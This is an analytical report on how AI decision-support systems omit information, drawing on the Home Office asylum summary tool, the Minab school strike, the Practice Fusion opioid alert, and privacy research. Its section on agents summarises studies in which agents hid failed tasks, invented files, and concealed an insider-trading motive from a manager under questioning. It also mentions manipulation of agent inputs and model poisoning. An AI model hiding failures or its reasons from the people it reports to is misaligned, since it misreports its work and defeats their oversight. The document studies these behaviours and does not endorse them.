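Electronic Immigration Network's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* names the barristers who wrote the legal opinion as Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Their opinion is a considered argument written for a campaigning client, not a ruling. They conclude that not telling claimants about the tool is likely to be unlawful, because fairness entitles claimants to know about it and see what it produced. They also see a significant risk that caseworkers who rely on a summary will fail to consider relevant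 evidence, which is a ground for challenging a decision in court. They argue that the Home Office has a heightened duty to find out how accurate its tools are before depending on them.

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) also points out that nobody outside the Home Office can tell how errors vary with a claimant's nationality or language. The pilot compared outcomes for the most common nationality and found no significant difference, but the Home Office accepts that the numbers were too small to test every group. The error rate for interviews interpreted from a less common language could therefore be much higher than the 9% average.

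### Forty-five failures in 203 summaries

Reports that 45 of 203 summaries had failed a check since the rollout began to appear in October 2026. Illingworth traces the figure to the Home Office's response to a freedom-of-information request about quality checks after deployment, which is published on the website WhatDoTheyKnow. Open Rights Group's report of 12 October, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, drew on the results. So the count comes from Home Office specialists, although the group's report made it widely known.

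Of the 203 summaries, the specialists passed 139 and failed 45 (22%), with no result stated for the other 19. Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review, where reviewers looked at 56 and failed 30, or 15% of the 203. Open Rights Group describes both rates as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The 22% rate clearly is, if the sample was random. The 15% rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the true rate could still be around 10%.

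The two rates also measure different things. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. Since the rollout, a summary fails only if reviewers judge it useless for understanding a case or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. Illingworth reports that one of the marking form's five criteria, "relevance", covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. But a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

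A summary that accurately covers the woman's journey, family and previous visa applications, but omits the police visit, could therefore pass. It would fail only if the reviewer thought the omission made it useless as an introduction to the case. So the 22% figure is a poor estimate of how often the tool leaves out something important, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The relevance scores would be much more informative, but the Home Office has not published them.

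Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. That figure is a rough estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. It is based on an assumed 17,515 cases a month for four months, or about 70,000 in total, but the tool was in general use for only the last few days of April. Counting only May to July gives 0.4%.

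If the reviewers chose them at random, 203 summaries would be a reasonable sample for estimating an error rate, even from a million. The small percentage checked matters more for claimants, because specialists checked every summary in the pilot and kept the faulty ones from caseworkers, but now check only a few in every thousand. If 15% of 50,000 summaries were unfit for use, about 7,500 claims would have involved a bad summary, and specialists would have caught about 30 of them.

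Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth reasonably cautions that people underuse voluntary channels like this, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how many summaries were faulty. For the same reason, the inbox can't replace systematic checks.

The sources so far document error rates and weak safeguards, but none traces a wrongly refused claim to a faulty summary. Such a case would be hard to find while claimants don't know that a summary exists. The borders inspectorate is considering whether to examine the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it has committed to publishing updated evaluations.

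### A note outside the target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

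The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. American intelligence had correctly identified the compound as military years earlier. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

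According to Bloomberg's sources, an American analyst noticed the changes by 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database as a system from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building more than once, but nobody updated the entry.

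The entry then went into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and plan strikes. The school site, still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was one of its recommended targets for the first day.

Several later checks might have caught the mistake, but they were short of time or staff. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and with Maven, work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Central Command carried out the strike, and cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Target vetting, a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it remains unclear whether anyone used it for Minab.

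A basic search would probably have raised doubts, since the school appeared even in Iranian business listings. At ten minutes per search, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which is one working day for 21 people or about a month for the one remaining member of the civilian-harm team. Staff could also have done much of this checking in earlier years, because the military had long kept many of these sites on file.

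### Who was supposed to notice?

In the first detailed explanation, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign, who thought that the people who compile target lists had missed the changes or failed to enter them in the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. Much of this account describes how the military normally picks fixed targets, so it shows what probably happened at Minab rather than what the sources witnessed.

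Bloomberg reported in September that, according to officials, some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The reporters could not establish why the staff expected this.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They also said staff often come to understand tools like Maven differently from what the contracts specify.

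These accounts are largely compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and Maven passed it on. If the officials are right, some staff then took the absence of a warning as a sign that the label was correct, which is what *MDEF-AI* calls "AI Omission Trust". The aid in Skitka's flight experiment gave warnings but missed some problems, whereas Maven may have had no function for giving such warnings, in which case the absence of one was no evidence that the label was correct.

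Palantir's later changes make this more plausible. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and the feature has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. So software can do at least part of what the staff apparently expected. Palantir's denial covers contractual responsibility and faults in the program, but it does not address whether the military or the company should have made Maven's limits clearer to its users.

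Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude, which Albergotti says scanned and summarised documents. None of these reports shows what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab file. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose to attack a school.

The strength of the evidence varies a good deal from claim to claim:

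| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have; unnamed officials say the Pentagon's inquiry also found the US responsible |
| The site had visibly become a school | Commercial satellite images |
| An analyst recorded the change in 2019 in an unconnected tool | Unnamed officials |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Unnamed officials; Palantir denies that this was its job |
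| A fault in Maven caused the strike | No public evidence; Palantir denies it |

The identification of the fragments comes from Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Both that article and the Hindustan Times repeat Bloomberg's reporting on Maven, so having several articles that describe staff over-relying on AI adds little to the evidence. Officials under investigation may find it convenient to blame software, and Palantir has an interest in denying fault.

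The most important missing source is the Pentagon's own report. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* described delays in July. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give a committee the report within 30 days of finishing it.

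As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this went beyond negligence. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the report.

Casualty figures differ too. In March, Livingstone reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. Bloomberg later put the total at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's early April count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a teacher's unborn child. Of the three counts, only the prosecutor's has a full breakdown. The sources don't explain the differences,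 but all put the number of children killed above 100.

### Lost in the summary, missing from the file

In Chanda and Banerjee's scheme, the asylum tool's omissions are processing errors because the tool receives the whole transcript but can still leave out the one answer that matters. The omission at Minab was an input error, since the crucial note never reached the system.

Reading the source would help only the caseworker, who can find the police visit in the transcript if she has time to read it. An officer who reread everything in the target database would have found the same wrong label. He would have needed to check other sources, and nothing on the screen would have given him a particular reason to.

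Maven may still have had one useful fact, the age of the evidence. The Decoder cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If 1% of military sites change their use each year, about 7% of labels would be out of date after seven years, or nearly 70 sites in a list of 1,000. A system that displayed the date of the newest image, or moved the oldest entries to a separate list for review, could have raised doubts about Minab without access to the analyst's note. If Maven had the date but gave it too little prominence, it underweighted information it had, in addition to lacking information it needed. The published accounts don't show whether this happened.

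The Home Office and the head of Central Command have both defended their systems by saying that a person makes the final decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems shape the decision before that person is involved. They note that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons doesn't cover decision-support software, partly on the assumption that it leaves human judgement intact. But a person can correct an omission only if they have a way to find the missing fact and time to look for it. Asylum caseworkers have the transcript, though the Home Office introduced the tool so that they would spend less time on it. The staff who approved the Minab target had very little time, and the analyst's note was in a system that did not feed into theirs.

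## When is information left out on purpose?

Sometimes a person or company gains if the people reading a decision-support system's output don't learn something. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone wanted the Home Office's tool to drop facts from interviews, or wanted to keep the analyst's note from the people choosing targets in Iran. Economists have studied deliberate withholding mainly among sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, hiding a fact doesn't work.

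### The unravelling argument

Suppose three companies sell sepsis alerts, and each has an independent test of its own product. One alert catches 80% of cases, one 60% and one 40%. Hospitals know the three results, but not which company has which. They will pay £1,000 for each percentage point of cases they expect an alert to catch.

If all three companies stay silent, a hospital expects 60% from each and offers each £60,000. The company with the best alert can get £80,000 by publishing its test, so it does. A silent company must now have a result of 60% or 40%, so the hospital offers it only £50,000. The company with the 60% alert then does better by publishing too. Only the company with the 40% alert is still silent, so hospitals can work out its result.

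Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit this "unravelling" argument to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published it in 1981. If it holds, governments don't need to force sellers to disclose anything. But it can fail if any of these is true:

- Products differ in more than one way that matters.
- Some sellers don't know the quality of their own product.
- Disclosure costs something.
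- Disclosure changes how sellers compete with one another.
- Some buyers won't pay more for better quality.
- Buyers want different things.
- Buyers don't know the range of quality on offer.
- Buyers draw the wrong conclusion from silence.

If publishing a test costs £15,000, for example, the company with the best alert still gains by publishing. The company with the 60% alert would keep only £45,000 if it published, so it doesn't publish and receives £50,000.

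Sometimes all the companies in an industry want to withhold the same information. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harms, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because disclosure would have reduced demand for all of them. Makers of language models could have a similar reason to leave tests of position effects out of their main results, though nobody has shown that this is why they do it.

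Forcing companies to disclose information can also backfire. A drug company that has to publish every finding about side effects may run fewer studies of them. Similarly, a supplier that had to publish how often its summaries omit important facts might stop measuring it.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested how people interpret silence. In their game, senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. Users of decision-support systems often lack such feedback. Hospitals, for example, rarely test patients whom an alert did not flag.

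### When readers don't know what the system had

The receivers in that game knew that the sender had the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release forecasts, and allowed for the possibility that a manager has nothing to release. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises the result for product quality as sellers with bad products hiding among sellers who don't know how good their products are.

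Suppose many companies sell sepsis alerts, the three levels of quality are equally common, and half of the companies at each level have never tested their product. Companies with a result of 80% or 60% publish it. Among the silent companies, three are untested for every one that is hiding a 40%, so a hospital expects an average of 55% from them. A company with a 40% result has no reason to publish, because it gets £55,000 by staying silent and would get £40,000 by publishing.

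The reader of an AI summary is usually in the hospital's position. If the summary of the woman with the arthritic knee doesn't mention an ulcer, her doctor can't tell whether she never had one, the software didn't receive that part of her record, the model dropped it by accident, or it was left out on purpose.

A problem's absence from a patient summary is also usually good news, the opposite of the unravelling case. Suppose 5% of similar patients have had a bleeding ulcer and the software mentions it for 80% of them. A patient whose summary doesn't mention an ulcer then has about a 1% chance of having had one. If somebody set the software never to mention ulcers, the chance would be 5%, but a doctor who hadn't been told would still assume 1% and couldn't detect the change from any single summary.

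Some deliberate omissions are proper, such as leaving a patient's psychiatric history out of a summary for a receptionist. Honesty can conflict with confidentiality. In the cases below, however, the reader had a good claim to the information.

### An alert that a drug maker paid for

The best-documented case of deliberate omission in decision support involves Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that generally gave doctors its medical-records software for free. It earned part of its income from drug companies that paid it to create alerts. In January 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in a press release, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, that the company had admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker. The fullest account is the department's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion agreed was true and which calls the opioid maker "Pharma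 Co. X".

The two companies began talking in 2013. Early on, they considered screening patients for whether long-term opioid treatment suited them, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. They dropped this idea and developed an alert to increase sales of extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose and death. Practice Fusion estimated that the alert would bring the drug maker 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. The $959,700 contract took effect in March 2016. It stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of the drug maker's products.

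Two weeks later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain, which advised doctors to prefer other treatments and, if they did start opioids, to begin with immediate-release ones. Staff working on the alert at both companies read the guideline but used none of its recommendations. They also took a list of treatments from a medical journal article but ignored its list of risk factors for overdose and its advice on preventing misuse.

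The finished software prompted doctors to record a pain score, then to ask some patients more about their pain, and then to make a treatment plan using an alphabetical menu of nine options. One option was "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)", which the drug maker's marketers had helped to add. The menu listed it alongside physical therapy and paracetamol, without indicating that doctors should normally try those first.

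A doctor could have confirmed that every item on that menu was a real treatment for pain, but the menu lacked the order of preference, the warnings and the screening for abuse. The alert omitted the risks and underweighted the safer treatments. The software also offered extended-release opioids for patients who should not have been considered for them, such as people with mild pain or people who had never taken an opioid, so the case isn't purely one of omission.

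The alert ran from July 2016 to spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times. In December 2016, Practice Fusion showed its own data to the drug maker. Of the five types of drug in the data, extended-release opioids were the worst at reducing pain, and only 39% of patients who took them reported less pain. One of the drug maker's lawyers was at the meeting and considered pausing the programme. Practice Fusion then supplied documents for a legal review, and these left out the programme's commercial aim.

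Doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. This is weak evidence that the alerts caused the difference, since doctors who treat more people in pain would also see more alerts. There is much stronger evidence that the companies intended the alerts to increase prescribing. The settlement also covered 13 other alerts that drug companies sponsored, but the claims about those remain allegations.

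Unravelling could hardly have protected these doctors, because the companies planned the messages as unbranded, and the alert itself gave doctors no reason to ask what a drug maker would want to leave out. A label naming the sponsor might have helped, but perhaps not much. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that people don't discount biased advice enough even when they know about the bias, and that advisers may exaggerate more once they have disclosed it.

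### Owners, states and tampering

The owner of a language model can restrict what it mentions through training, hidden instructions, or a filter on its answers. A state can require such restrictions. For example, China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which gives providers a reason to leave out some political facts. When a model skips one event in an otherwise fluent answer, readers get no sign that they should look elsewhere, as they would from an open refusal.

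Researchers can measure the effect of a restriction by asking a system the same question with and without it and counting the facts that disappear. Gringras's test with the alprazolam question comes close to this, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic meant Claude to withhold the tapering schedule from patients.

Someone who can alter a model, its instructions or the documents it reads could also make it leave out information without the owner's knowledge. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worried on a podcast about a "rogue developer" who might poison a model. Michael was explaining the Pentagon's concerns about depending on Anthropic, with which it was in dispute, and gave no example of this happening.

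An outsider may be able to make a model underweight information by adding other material, without removing anything. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models advising a client after someone else had added manipulative material to the models' inputs. In financial cases, GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency, even though it had the client's limits on tying up money. The researchers had set the right answer in advance from the genuine evidence, so the new advice was wrong by the client's own standards.

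### Agents that don't report failures

A language model working as an agent can use tools such as file readers and web searches, but its user often sees only the final report. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents admit when something goes wrong. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and made each task impossible to complete as requested. The instructions did not encourage the agents to hide anything.

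| What went wrong | What the agent didn't report | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file wouldn't open | That it hadn't read the file | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | That the file was inadequate | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file wouldn't open, but a similar one would | That it had used the other file | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| There was no tool for downloading a file | That the download had failed | 72.0% | 72.5% |
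| The file to download didn't exist | That the download had failed | 60.7% | 0% |

Models varied widely in how often they hid the problem. When the file wouldn't open, GPT-4.1 did so in 27.5% of tasks and Kimi-K2 in 97.5%. There were only 40 tasks of each kind, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Many of the answers also contained false statements. One agent that was looking for a dose of the anticoagulant Xarelto found none, then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When the file they were supposed to download didn't exist, agents invented one and passed it off as real in 45% of tasks on average. GPT-5 often invented files too, but labelled them as synthetic. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to deceive less, which the researchers think probably explains its perfect score on these tasks. It still hid most failures in three of the other four kinds of task.

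Some of the concealment came from the form of the request. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which left little room to report a problem. Removing that requirement lowered the concealment rates of three models from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual cut their rates from 64–83% to 25–50%.

Guo and colleagues call the behaviour deception, but they define it as a final report that makes a failed task look successful, which doesn't require intent. They suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents treat an error message as a minor glitch. If so, these agents resemble the garden-hose study's agents, which left out a shop's rule with no sign of meaning to hide it.

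*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of intention. In the simulation, an agent manages a firm's investments and receives a secret tip about a merger. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager, and answers a direct question about whether it knew of the merger. The researchers compared single agents with teams of three, using seven models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. The prompts contained no instructions to use or conceal the tip.

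Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams did so in 68.2%. Single agents traded, hid the reason in their report and kept hiding it when questioned in 31.0% of runs, and teams did so in 62.2%. Among runs with a trade on the tip, the concealment therefore lasted through questioning in 88% for single agents and 91% for teams. Working in a team made the improper trade more likely, but had much less effect on whether the agents admitted it afterwards.

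In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that it needed to answer the manager without revealing the tip. In its reply, it attributed the trade to market trends and technical indicators. Such a reply could contain only true statements about the market and still mislead the manager about why the agent traded.

These rates are poor evidence of how often current products conceal things. The first study is fairly realistic, since broken tools and missing files are common at work, but its figures apply only once something has gone wrong. If a tool fails in 2% of an agent's jobs and the agent hides 62.5% of those failures, the user gets a misleading report in 1.25% of jobs. The insider-trading scenario is much more contrived. It gives the agent a tempting secret in every run, and the highest rate of sustained concealment, 87% for teams, came when the prompt put the firm's survival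 at stake. Both studies also used models well behind today's best. They are still good evidence that agents can hide failures and reasons without being instructed to.

### What would show intent

A single omission is weak evidence of intent because accidental omissions are common. Suppose one summary tool in 100 is rigged never to mention ulcers, while the others miss them 20% of the time. After one missed ulcer, the chance that the tool is rigged rises from 1% to about 5%. After three in a row, it is 56% if the accidental misses are independent.

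Repeated omissions often aren't independent of each other. Nobody planned the timolol failure, for example, but it affected every patient who used the eye drops. Repetition can therefore show that the cause is systematic without showing that anyone intended it. Gaps that consistently favour one party are more suspicious, for example if a tool omits the side effects of a sponsor's drugs but lists those of rival drugs. Even that pattern could come from training data that overrepresents the sponsor's own publications.

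Investigators also need to show that whoever designed the system knew about the missing information and had a reason to leave it out. In the Practice Fusion case, this evidence came from outside the software. Records of the first design call show that success meant more prescriptions of the drug maker's products. Emails showed that staff had the CDC guideline while they were building the alert. One employee had told colleagues to keep the estimated return on investment out of the written proposal and explain it in person. An investigator who saw only the menu might have attributed the missing warnings to careless design.

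A language model's logs can show whether it received the fact, and its private reasoning may show that it considered the fact and decided not to mention it. That reasoning isn't conclusive, because it may not reflect what produced the answer. An experiment that changes only the model's motive can provide better evidence. If an agent doesn't mention the merger tip to a manager who would punish its use, but reports the tip when the manager has said that using it is allowed, the agent probably didn't forget it.

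## How does omission differ from data exposure?

A data exposure sends information to someone who should not have it, while an omission keeps information from someone who needs it. A clinic's software would expose data if it emailed the record of the woman with the arthritic knee to her neighbour, whereas leaving her bleeding ulcer out of the summary her doctor reads is an omission. Both put her at risk, but she would probably consider the omission worse.

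| | Data exposure | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Usually the person the information is about | Whoever the decision affects |
| What it leaves behind | A copy in the wrong hands, and often a log of how it got there | An output that looks complete, and an untouched source |
| When harm appears | When somebody misuses the information, which may be years later or never | After somebody acts on the incomplete output |
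| Whether anyone can undo it | Rarely, because nobody can make a recipient forget | Easily before the decision, often not after it |
| What counts as a fix | Stopping the leak and limiting what recipients can do with the information | Getting the fact to the decision-maker in time |

People harmed by an omission may not appear in the data at all. At Minab, the missing fact was about a building, and most of the dead were pupils inside it.

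The two failures also differ in how long people have to correct them. A company can replace a leaked password, but a patient has no similar remedy for a leaked diagnosis. An omission can be fully corrected until somebody acts on it. One phone call about the ulcer would fix the woman's summary, but once she has taken the ibuprofen and started to bleed, correcting the summary helps only future patients.

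### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually sort failures under three headings. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed it, and availability means that the people entitled to it can get it when they need it. Exposure is a failure of confidentiality, but the omission of the woman's ulcer doesn't fit neatly under any of the three.

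Nobody has read the patient's record without permission, so confidentiality is intact. The record is unaltered and every sentence of the summary agrees with it, so both would pass the usual tests of integrity. Counting completeness as part of integrity would be a stretch, because a summary is supposed to be incomplete. The record is also available, because the doctor can open it at any time.

Some causes of omission do fit the standard categories of security failure. The analyst's note about the school in Minab was in a tool that did not feed the target database, which is close to a failure of availability. An attacker who made a model drop certain facts would be damaging its integrity. But usually every system works as its security team intended, so a summary tool that regularly leaves out ulcers could pass a security audit.

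### One set of norms for both failures

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, handles the two failures better. It defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the context in which people shared it. According to *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), a flow can be inappropriate because of the sender, the recipient, the type of information, or the terms on which it is shared. Medical norms allow a hospital to tell the woman's doctor about her ulcer, but not to tell her neighbour. A rule that only marked the ulcer as secret could not distinguish the doctor from the neighbour.

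The norms that forbid some flows of information also lead people to expect others. The woman told the hospital about the ibuprofen so that doctors would know. It would be odd to say that the summary invaded her privacy by leaving out the ibuprofen, and work on contextual integrity mostly covers flows that happen, not ones that don't. But once somebody has written down who should learn what, and for which purpose, a message can fall short by containing too much or too little.

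*It Takes Two* (2026), which proposes a way to train models on such norms, divides the information available for a task into two sets. One contains the minimum needed to do the task, and the other contains everything unnecessary or inappropriate for it. The two failures then have separate measures:

recall = needed items in the output / all needed items

leakage = withheld items in the output / all items to withhold

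This division is stricter than most readers would want because it does not allow for harmless extra details. For example, mentioning an old flu jab wastes a line of a summary, but few people would consider it a leak.

### Ten items from one record

Suppose software drafts a message to the pharmacist who will choose the woman's painkiller, using ten items from her file. The pharmacist needs six of them: her arthritis, the failure of paracetamol, her ulcer, her kidney function, her blood pressure and her lack of allergies. The pharmacist has no reason to see the other four: her rent arrears, her son's conviction, an abortion in 1975 and a complaint she made about a previous doctor.

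| Draft | Needed items included | Private items included | Recall | Leakage | Recall minus leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| A blank message | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Short: arthritis, paracetamol, ulcer | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| Long: all needed items except the ulcer, plus the rent arrears | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 83% | 25% | 58 |
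| Ideal | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The last column shows the score that an earlier training method used as its reward, according to *It Takes Two*. A draft that exposes everything gets the same score as one that omits everything. The long draft also scores higher than the short one, although it reveals her debts and omits the one fact that would rule out ibuprofen.

Weighting the items corrects the ranking. If the ulcer has a weight of 24 and each of the other needed items has a weight of 1, the weights the NOHARM benchmark gives to severe and mild harms, recall is 90% for the short draft and 17% for the long one. Goel and Gurevych use a stricter test, in which a message succeeds only if it includes every needed item and leaks if it includes even one private item. Both drafts fail that test, and only the long one leaks.

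Which items are needed and which are private also depends on the recipient. If the message were going to the volunteer who drives her to hospital, the ulcer would become private and her address would become necessary.

People often disagree about items like these. *RedactionBench* (2026), by Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues at A10 Networks, compared hand-made labels for 200 documents with the choices of 85 participants. The participants agreed with 89.4% of the labels for information that should always be removed and 94.1% of those for text that is safe to keep, but only 47.7% of those for items that depend on context. These context-dependent items have little effect on the benchmark's main score, because a system normally gains nothing by removing one and loses nothing by leaving it in. Leading models with tools scored 0.81 on 48 of the documents, compared with 0.77 for people,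 but that doesn't show that the models can make context-dependent judgments, such as whether a pharmacist should know about an ulcer.

### A filter that removed too much

Goel and Gurevych provide the clearest evidence that preventing exposure can cause omission. They tested 15 AI agents on 117 tasks in a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. In each task the agent had to send or post something, and its files contained items it had to share and items it had to leave out.

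On average, the agents included everything needed in 68.8% of tasks and leaked something in 67.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to sending the whole file: 96.6% of its messages were complete, and 98.3% leaked something. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of tasks, but it refused or deflected 41.9% of them and completed 44.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%, so an agent can do fairly well on both.

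The researchers then used a separate model as a filter to remove private items from three agents' drafts before they were sent. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of complete messages fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. For every 100 tasks, the filter prevented about 27 leaks and made about 41 otherwise complete messages incomplete. It removed between 1.3 and 2.0 items per message, and because it had no information about the task, some of these were items the recipient needed.

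These percentages shouldn't be read as rates in everyday use. The researchers found their tasks with an automated search that favoured situations in which other models completed the task but leaked information. The search gave no credit when those models failed, so it probably missed many tasks where agents tend to leave out needed facts. The benchmark is therefore better at provoking exposure than omission.

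Omission was also harder to score. A text-matching program and a language model agreed in 97.7% of cases on whether a message leaked data, but in only 84.8% on whether it was complete. The program often missed needed items that an agent had reworded.

### Methods that improved both

Instructions to the agents worked much better than the filter. Goel and Gurevych tested three instructions on the same agents. The first was to read only what the task required and leave out neighbouring items. The second gave four principles, such as whether an item is necessary and whether it suits the recipient. The third required the agent, before writing anything, to name the recipient and state what that person may appropriately learn.

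All three instructions reduced leakage, to between 12.5% and 15.4%, and raised the share of complete messages by 16 to 23 percentage points. Naming the recipient raised completeness the most, from 63.2% to 86.3%, though part of that gain probably came from GPT-5.4 refusing fewer tasks. The paper describes the instructions as strictly better than the filter, which isn't quite right, since the filter had the lowest leakage. But few people would accept 41 spoiled messages in 100 to reduce leakage by a few more percentage points.

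It makes sense that thinking about the recipient helps with both omission and data exposure. An agent that has worked out that the pharmacist is choosing a painkiller has a reason to include the ulcer and leave out the rent arrears. The filter used only the draft, and an ulcer looks like private information.

*It Takes Two* applies the same idea during training. The model first explains in writing why a task needs certain items and why others should be withheld. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one guided by the reasons for sharing and the other by the reasons for withholding. The student learns to match both at once, which amounts to multiplying their probabilities instead of averaging them.

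Suppose the sharing teacher gives a 50% chance to mentioning the ulcer next and 40% to mentioning the rent arrears, while the withholding teacher gives 50% and 1%. Averaging these probabilities would make the ulcer 2.4 times as likely as the arrears. If the teachers have equal weight, the student instead uses the square root of the product of their probabilities, which makes the ulcer about eight times as likely. Either teacher can therefore make an item unlikely to be mentioned by giving it a very low probability. This helps keep the arrears private, but if the withholding teacher wrongly treated the ulcer as private, the student would learn to omit it. Each training example comes with the correct division into two sets.

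The paper reports that the method consistently did better than training on a single score, including on tasks unlike those in its training data. The models had only four to eight billion parameters, so it is less clear how much the method would help the largest models.

A filter can also work if it has the right information. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) studied a kind of exposure in which an assistant removes something and then mentions the removal. In one conversation, a user who wanted to share some code asked the assistant to remove a password from it first. The assistant did so, then added a comment that quoted the password.

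In tests of six models on 100 tasks, after a user had withdrawn an item, about half of the texts mentioned the edit. A reader who saw only the finished text could recover the item from 13.7% of texts written in ordinary conversations and 13.4% of those written by agents working with files. A filter that deleted the telltale sentences cut these figures to 1.3% and 3.1%. The share of texts that kept all the required content rose slightly, from 86.5% to 87.7% in conversations and from 84.4% to 86.3% for agents.

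This filter's task was easier than that of the filter that spoiled so many messages, because it only had to detect sentences about edits. It also used the benchmark's lists of what the user had withdrawn and what had to stay. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a real product would need another source for this information.

They also tried making the models put everything meant for the recipient in a separate field of a structured reply. In the conversation tasks, this almost eliminated recovery of the withdrawn items, but 17.8% of requests produced no usable text, a failure that a user would at least notice. About the same share of requests as before produced a text that included the required content and hid the withdrawn item.

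### When a visible gap is useful

Announcing a removal can be appropriate. Zhang and colleagues distinguish statements that reveal the item itself from vaguer ones, such as "I removed the medical detail." The vague version reveals a little more than it should to a stranger, but it would give the woman's pharmacist good reason to phone her doctor.

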